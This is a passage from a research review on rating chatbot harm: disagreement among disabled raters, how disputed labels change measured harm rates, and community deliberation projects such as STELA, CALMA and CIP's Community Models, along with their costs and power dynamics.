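The raters agreed much less about the chatbots' replies. Three models answered every prompt, and two of the four raters judged each of the 525 replies as harmful or safe. Each pair's judgements were compared, and they differed on 143 replies (27.2%), with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31. Raters disagreed most often over replies that denied people's rights and over advice about disability identity, such as encouraging someone to hide a disability, where they split on a third of cases. Kappa was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18) and highest for physical danger and stereotyping.

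This pattern makes sense. When one prompt asked how a blind person could cook an egg, a model suggested touching a hot pan, which sighted people can also recognise as dangerous. But whether praise for a disabled athlete is patronising depends on taste and past experience, even among disabled people.

Kim and colleagues sent the 143 disputed replies to a fifth rater, who called 57 of them harmful. The measured harm rate then rose from 17.5% to 23.6%, but this doesn't mean that the fifth rater discovered harm that the others had missed. The first figure simply left out every disputed reply. Other ways of handling those replies give very different results:

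| Treatment of the 143 disputed replies | Harmful replies | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The rule in the last row gives each disabled rater a veto and produces three times the harm rate of the rule in the first row. The harm rate depends heavily on the rule, even though disabled people supplied all the original verdicts.

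The fifth rater, who settled the most contested cases, had expertise in red-teaming but no lived experience of disability. In 86 of those cases, this rater overruled a disabled rater who had seen harm. Kim and colleagues say that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category. They conclude that testing for disability harm requires people with relevant experience. That is plausible, but one person's verdicts on disputed replies are weak evidence for it, and the study had no comparison group of non-disabled raters judging all 525 replies.

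Kim, Tanase and Mallon were also among the raters, so the people who defined the categories helped to apply them. They acknowledge that their team had no lived experience of being deaf or hard of hearing and relied instead on workshop participants and published work. Most of this disabled panel would therefore be closer to out-group than in-group raters when judging a joke about a deaf man. A developer that recruits "disabled raters" for such a joke could also use people with other disabilities in place of deaf people without realising it.

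### Where affected raters add most

In-group raters seem most likely to see more harm than other raters do in remarks that attack their group without abusive words, such as the pointed mention of a killer's race. They seem most likely to see less harm in sarcasm about prejudice and in harmless remarks that mention their group. The difference is small where the signs are obvious. Goyal and colleagues' rater pools rarely differed about swearing, and Aquilina and colleagues' raters found distress at almost identical rates (77.2% and 77.1%) in posts selected for distress.

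This suggests spending money on in-group raters selectively. Goyal and colleagues recommend using specialised pools for comments that refer to an identity. That is a sensible starting point, though a crowd could probably label the most blatant slurs correctly. In-group raters should also see harmless material. They need both comments that a crowd has flagged, so that they can correct its false alarms, and comments it has passed, so that they can find the harm it missed.

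A yes-or-no label can't show how badly a joke hurts someone. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm.

### Separating identity, context and expertise

A better experiment would vary what raters know separately from who they are. Deaf and hearing raters would judge the same jokes, some cruel and some harmless. Within each group, the researchers would randomly choose half to receive context, such as who wrote the joke and for what audience. They would also train a random half of each group, using examples that deaf people had explained. Crossing the three factors gives eight groups of raters:

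| | No context, no training | Context only | Training only | Context and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hearing raters | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If context alone removed the gap between deaf and hearing raters, a developer could fix much of the problem by adding a note to the screen. If training removed it, hearing raters could learn to apply deaf people's guidelines. A gap that remained after both would be better evidence that something about being deaf affects raters' judgements, whether years of experience or having more at stake. Researchers can't assign deafness at random, so other differences between the two groups could still contribute to the gap.

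Short training won't reproduce years of expertise, so the study should also include hearing sign-language interpreters and deaf people who have little contact with other deaf people. Existing evidence suggests expertise can make raters more lenient as well as stricter. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which amateur raters were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to call tweets sexist or racist.

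The experiment would need many raters if the gap were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like Aquilina and colleagues' 80.5% and 82.3%, researchers would need about 7,300 independent judgements from each side. Testing whether context removes such a gap would take about four times as many judgements in total. Researchers should also compare randomly chosen panels from the same group, to show how much disagreement arises by chance.

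Agreement with the in-group's own label would show only that members of a group think alike. To check labels of distress, researchers could ask the people who wrote the posts how they had felt and see which raters came closest. For jokes about deaf people, the author's feelings wouldn't settle whether a joke is demeaning. Researchers could instead ask a separate sample of deaf people how each joke affected them, then test how well each group of raters had predicted their answers.

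## What communities ask for when they deliberate, and who speaks for them

In most of these comparisons, raters answered questions that researchers had written. A deaf rater could mark a joke as toxic, but usually had no way to say what the chatbot should have written instead. Several research teams have made this possible by bringing members of a group together to discuss a chatbot's replies. Many of the participants' complaints were about things that toxicity forms don't cover.

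### From a remark to a rule

The most detailed example is Google DeepMind's *STELA*, in which Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked members of four American groups what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers chose women, African Americans, Latino people and Southeast Asian people because each group had a history of marginalisation and was feasible to recruit.

The researchers first asked outside experts, whose backgrounds included journalism and civil rights law, to list ways people insult each group online, such as implying that Latino people are in the country illegally. They turned each theme into a prompt for a language model, which wrote conversations in which a user leads a chatbot into an inappropriate reply. In most of the prompts, they requested something veiled or well-meaning, because they wanted borderline cases. For each session they picked 6 to 10 conversations that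 were neither plainly harmless nor very toxic.

A vendor recruited 44 people, between 9 and 12 from each group, for eight online focus groups. Participants first used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate the chatbot's replies were and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again anonymously. Each participant received $150 for about two hours. In each group's first session, the moderator asked what the conversations had left out, and the researchers used the answers to choose material for the second.

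Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept every rule that either of them had spotted and merged those that overlapped, which left 38. Four experts then checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said. A second review compared the rules with legal standards and human rights principles, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published list because the reviewers had not deferred to participants.

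Participants never voted on the rules, and a rule didn't need a minimum number of supporters. The list is therefore a good record of what people raised but a poor guide to how many would agree with any one rule. Collective Constitutional AI did measure support, by putting each statement to a vote.

### What the rules added

Bergman and colleagues compared their list with the rules developers wrote for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, with some rules in more than one. The table gives the share of each list's rules in seven of the categories.

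| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Honest about being a chatbot | 16% | 21% | 0% | 11% |
| Respects human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpful | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Humble | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Factual | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |

The lists had much in common. Communities and developers both wanted chatbots to avoid harmful stereotypes and unqualified advice on money, law or medicine. The communities put more emphasis on citing sources, admitting uncertainty and explaining the context of social problems. They also didn't want chatbots to treat one culture as the norm. Nobody in the focus groups raised the right to privacy or existential risk, which appears in Claude's rules.

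The percentages probably exaggerate the differences. Participants saw only borderline conversations about identity, so they had little reason to ask for rules about weapons or self-harm. The categories also overlap, so another team could reasonably have sorted several rules differently. For example, the researchers put a rule against racial and religious prejudice under "impartial", although "harmless" covers stereotypes and "respects human rights" covers discrimination.

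Differences between the four communities are also hard to interpret. Only the Latino participants asked the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", but each community had discussed a different set of conversations, built around insults to its own members.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot says the user is likely to be eligible, but then adds that five years in industry mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". If a rater compared this reply with a flat refusal to discuss scholarships and chose the refusal, the reward model might learn that refusing is better. But participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage someone from applying. One wanted it to say that it couldn't tell and direct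 the user to somebody who could, which would be better than either reply.

In another conversation, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant said this was partly correct but ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Women similarly complained that a broadly accurate answer on the wage gap left out women who can't have children or don't want them. If raters had been asked whether these replies were toxic, they would probably have said no, and the complaints would have gone unrecorded.

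Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on their rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm more effectively than developers' rules. Constitutional AI can use any list of principles, so a developer could train one model on the 38 rules and another on its own rules, then have new people from the four communities compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The result would also depend on how well the grader applied the rules. One rule is that a chatbot should present several perspectives on a political issue but point out when one has much stronger factual support, which leaves a lot to the grader's judgement.

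### Letting participants lead the conversation

STELA's participants discussed conversations that researchers had prepared, whereas Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, let 56 disabled people question a chatbot themselves. The 19 focus groups usually had three members, partly so that people wouldn't go along with the others. A moderator opened with a prompt, such as a request for a story about a disabled person doing their job, and participants then took turns leading the conversation.

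They rarely called the replies blatantly offensive or toxic. They objected to subtler stereotypes that they knew from their own lives and the media, including able-bodied rescuers and stories that treat a disabled person's ordinary life as an inspiration.

Earlier research asked raters whether a reply was toxic, hateful or insulting, but people in a pilot study more often said that it perpetuated a stereotype. Gadiraju and colleagues therefore added questions about stereotypes, misinformation and how well the reply represented disability. A developer that used only the earlier questions could have collected labels from disabled people and still concluded that its chatbot had few problems.

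In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) went further and let participants invent the categories. MIT students and professionals from India talked to an AI history tutor about whatever they liked. They labelled the values they saw in its replies, grouped the labels, and met to decide which mattered most.

The MIT students' labels for one bland paragraph about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". The students and the Indian professionals both used the word "bias", but the professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. A developer that merged their labels would have one "bias" category with two meanings. Participants also made more precise requests during discussion. One wanted an American student who asks about "the first President" to be told about George Washington, but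 wanted an answer about the invention of printing to cover more than the West.

The researchers still influenced the process. Participants' early labels included "summary" and "introduction", and their labels related more to values after Soni and colleagues changed the training. The pilot groups were not representative, and the researchers left comparing models trained on the results for future work.

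### A model for one community

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, has also tried giving communities their own models. CIP's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets members propose and vote on principles. As in Collective Constitutional AI, only principles with high support in every opinion group are kept. When a user asks a question, a language model uses the principles to draft a reply, then checks and revises it. The principles guide the model as it answers, so the method does not involve fine-tuning.

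One of the partners was the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences. They knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so they wrote principles requiring the model always to put legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need. Ordinary raters might well have preferred a reply that told a worried user to speak to the parole officer, and adding more raters would not have corrected the mistake.

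Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian digital influencers also produced principles and models. But members of all three communities made little use of what they had built. According to CIP, this is because someone using a chatbot alone can usually get a suitable answer by asking for it, whereas a patient can't rewrite the rules of a hospital's triage system. If so, collective rules would be most useful where an institution imposes one system on many people.

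That is plausible, but low use could also mean that the principles made little difference to the replies. CIP reports no side-by-side comparison and suggests that others make one. It also found that people readily agree on abstract values such as fairness but have more trouble saying what a model should do differently. It now recommends starting with specific failures, much as STELA did with its prepared conversations.

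### Inferring norms from what a forum accepts

Discussion isn't always a safe way to learn a community's norms. Asking members of an eating-disorder support forum to judge hundreds of upsetting replies could harm them. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) instead treats the replies a community has already accepted as evidence of what it considers appropriate.

Software converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and compares each candidate reply with the replies that those posts received:

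score = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the candidate and an earlier reply, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If σ is 1 and there are only three earlier replies, a candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 scores 0.70, while one at distances of 1, 2 and 2 scores 0.29. The software records the higher-scoring reply as preferred, and DPO trains on the pair as if a person had chosen between them.

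On seven Reddit forums, the method gave the higher score to the reply that members had voted for in 57% to 72% of cases. A reward model trained on human preferences picked that reply in 65% to 80%. The researchers then applied the method to eating-disorder communities and to Russian-language forums that document a conflict. AI judges preferred its replies to those of a model fine-tuned on the same posts in about 54% to 58% of comparisons, according to the results table, though the text gives a higher figure for one forum. The judges considered relevance and authenticity, meaning how much a reply sounded like the community, but a reply can sound authentic and still encourage an eating disorder.

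The score measures how typical a reply is. The Reddit test compared each candidate with earlier replies that had lost the vote as well as those that had won, so a candidate did well by resembling what people usually wrote. This still pools people's views, though without using their votes, so a small faction's replies would score badly simply because they were rare, even if nobody objected to them.

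Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces a community's harmful norms, and that coordinated voting could manipulate it. Active members and moderators shape the signal, while people who only read, or who left because they felt unwelcome, contribute nothing. Accepting a post also does not mean consenting to have a model trained on it. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method for general-purpose chatbots, and would treat it as a tool for analysis unless a community has consented and can challenge the results.

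### Who counts as the community

Somebody has to decide who belongs to a community before anyone can ask what it wants. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues chose four demographic categories, and a vendor found people who fitted them and spoke fluent English. The researchers borrow their idea of community from sociology, where it implies a strong sense of collective identity. But their participants were anonymous to them and used two letters to identify themselves in the sessions. Twelve women recruited this way can describe their own experience, but other women haven't authorised them to speak on their behalf.

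Recruitment can be even narrower. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which studies how people might shape the values of AI research assistants, reports recruiting 12 people through personal academic networks. That may be enough to try out a workshop format, but it leaves out most of the people such assistants could affect.

Small groups also miss disagreement. If 10% of a community holds a view, there is a 39% chance that none of nine randomly chosen members will hold it. If a quarter disagrees with a rule, there is still about an 8% chance that all nine will support it. Of Gadiraju and colleagues' 56 participants, only two identified as deaf and 12 as hard of hearing, so their study provides little evidence of how deaf people judge jokes about deafness. Disabled people also disagree with one another, as DisaBench's raters did.

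Discussion can bring people's views closer together for good or bad reasons. Someone may change her mind after hearing about an experience she hasn't had, or because a confident speaker has worn her down. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce the inequalities of the society around them, and suggest smaller sessions for people whose views might otherwise go unheard. STELA's anonymous second rating is an easy partial remedy, since it lets a quiet participant disagree without defending herself.

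In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) argue for working with established online communities, which already have rules and ways to settle disputes. They give the hypothetical example of a mental health forum whose members disagree about which posts to remove. After discussion, the members agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now. A vote on whether each post was harmful might not have produced that distinction. However, Zent and colleagues concede that such discussions may amplify organisers and frequent contributors at the expense of everyone else.

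Conflicts between communities are harder to resolve, because the communities may share no forum or moderator. Bergman and colleagues noticed tensions between the rules, such as when being harmless means being less helpful, but did not settle which should take priority. CIP's voting method drops disputed principles, which leaves the model's behaviour on those questions unspecified.

A community's rule may also conflict with the rights of people outside it. Bergman and colleagues found some tension between participants' preferences and expert advice, and think deferring to the experts may sometimes be necessary. That is reasonable if a rule would hurt outsiders. But the developer usually chooses the experts, so it could use them to overrule a community whose rule is only inconvenient.

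### Who benefits from taking part

The main criticism of this work is that companies can take a community's knowledge without giving the community any power in return. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "participate" but ends with "they profit". It also discusses how the British ruled colonies through local chiefs in the 1920s and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. A company could similarly hold a few workshops, improve its product, and announce that the community had shaped it.

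Three of those researchers later co-wrote STELA, which is open to the same criticism. It consulted its participants carefully, but they could not use the chatbot, write the rules themselves or decide what Google DeepMind did with the rules. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory.

Better pay addresses part of the criticism. Gadiraju and colleagues paid participants $450 for about three hours, partly because the chatbot might produce something distressing. That is about $150 an hour, similar to what some lawyers now earn for training models and far more than most raters get. Paying this much treats lived experience as expertise, but it doesn't give participants any influence over the product.

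Communities could gain more from longer relationships with researchers. Zent and colleagues propose that researchers study a community's own rules and guides before asking members to explain themselves. Members would then discuss a model's mistakes in their usual forum, and the researchers would help improve something the community uses, such as its guides. Zent and colleagues also accept that participation is work and that researchers should pay for it when appropriate.

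They insist that communities must be able to refuse. Some Reddit forums are so tired of research that they have banned surveys. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, learned that researchers had tested AI-generated comments on them without permission. The forum now has guidelines for researchers, and Zent and colleagues consulted its moderators before writing about it. But permission from moderators isn't permission from every member, so the power to refuse may belong mainly to the people who already run the forum.

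Ownership gives a community more control than a right of refusal. Birhane and colleagues compare two language projects. In one, more than 400 people from over 20 countries created translation tests for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and chose their own roles, but companies with more money and computing power could still use the results without helping them. In the other project, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the data. They require any project that uses the data to benefit Māori people directly and to be carried out by them.

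The comparison suggests that running a project democratically won't protect its results if anyone can take them. But neither project was about harm judgements, and a single community can't own the rules of a chatbot that everyone uses. Birhane and colleagues add that workshops run by private companies are no substitute for democratic government, which citizens can hold to account.

### Discussion and crowd labelling compared

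STELA paid its participants $6,600 in total, an average of $1,650 per community. At DIVE's rate of pay and two minutes per verdict, the same money would buy about 5,500 crowd verdicts, enough for five on each of 1,100 outputs. The focus groups covered at most 80 conversations. These figures exclude the experts, the moderator, the vendor's fee, and the researchers' time spent turning transcripts into rules, which probably cost more than the participants did. Crowd labelling has overheads too, but much of that work is easier to automate.

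Crowd methods also reach far more people. PRISM had 1,500 participants, and ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, used 49,000 crowdworkers to check about 14 million images. Gerard and Volkova's method drew on about 9.2 million Reddit posts without paying for labels. Repeating STELA with 100 communities would cost only about $165,000 in payments to participants, but it would require 200 moderated sessions, and somebody would have to reconcile the resulting rules.

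Price per verdict isn't a fair comparison, however, because a rule can apply to millions of outputs while a crowd verdict applies to one. If a $6,600 discussion produces the rule that a chatbot shouldn't send parolees to their parole officers, raters or AI graders can check every output for that mistake. But the discussion can't show how common the mistake is or how many parolees would agree with the rule. A sensible developer would pay for the discussion first, use the results to write its guidelines and rating form, and then pay more people to apply them.
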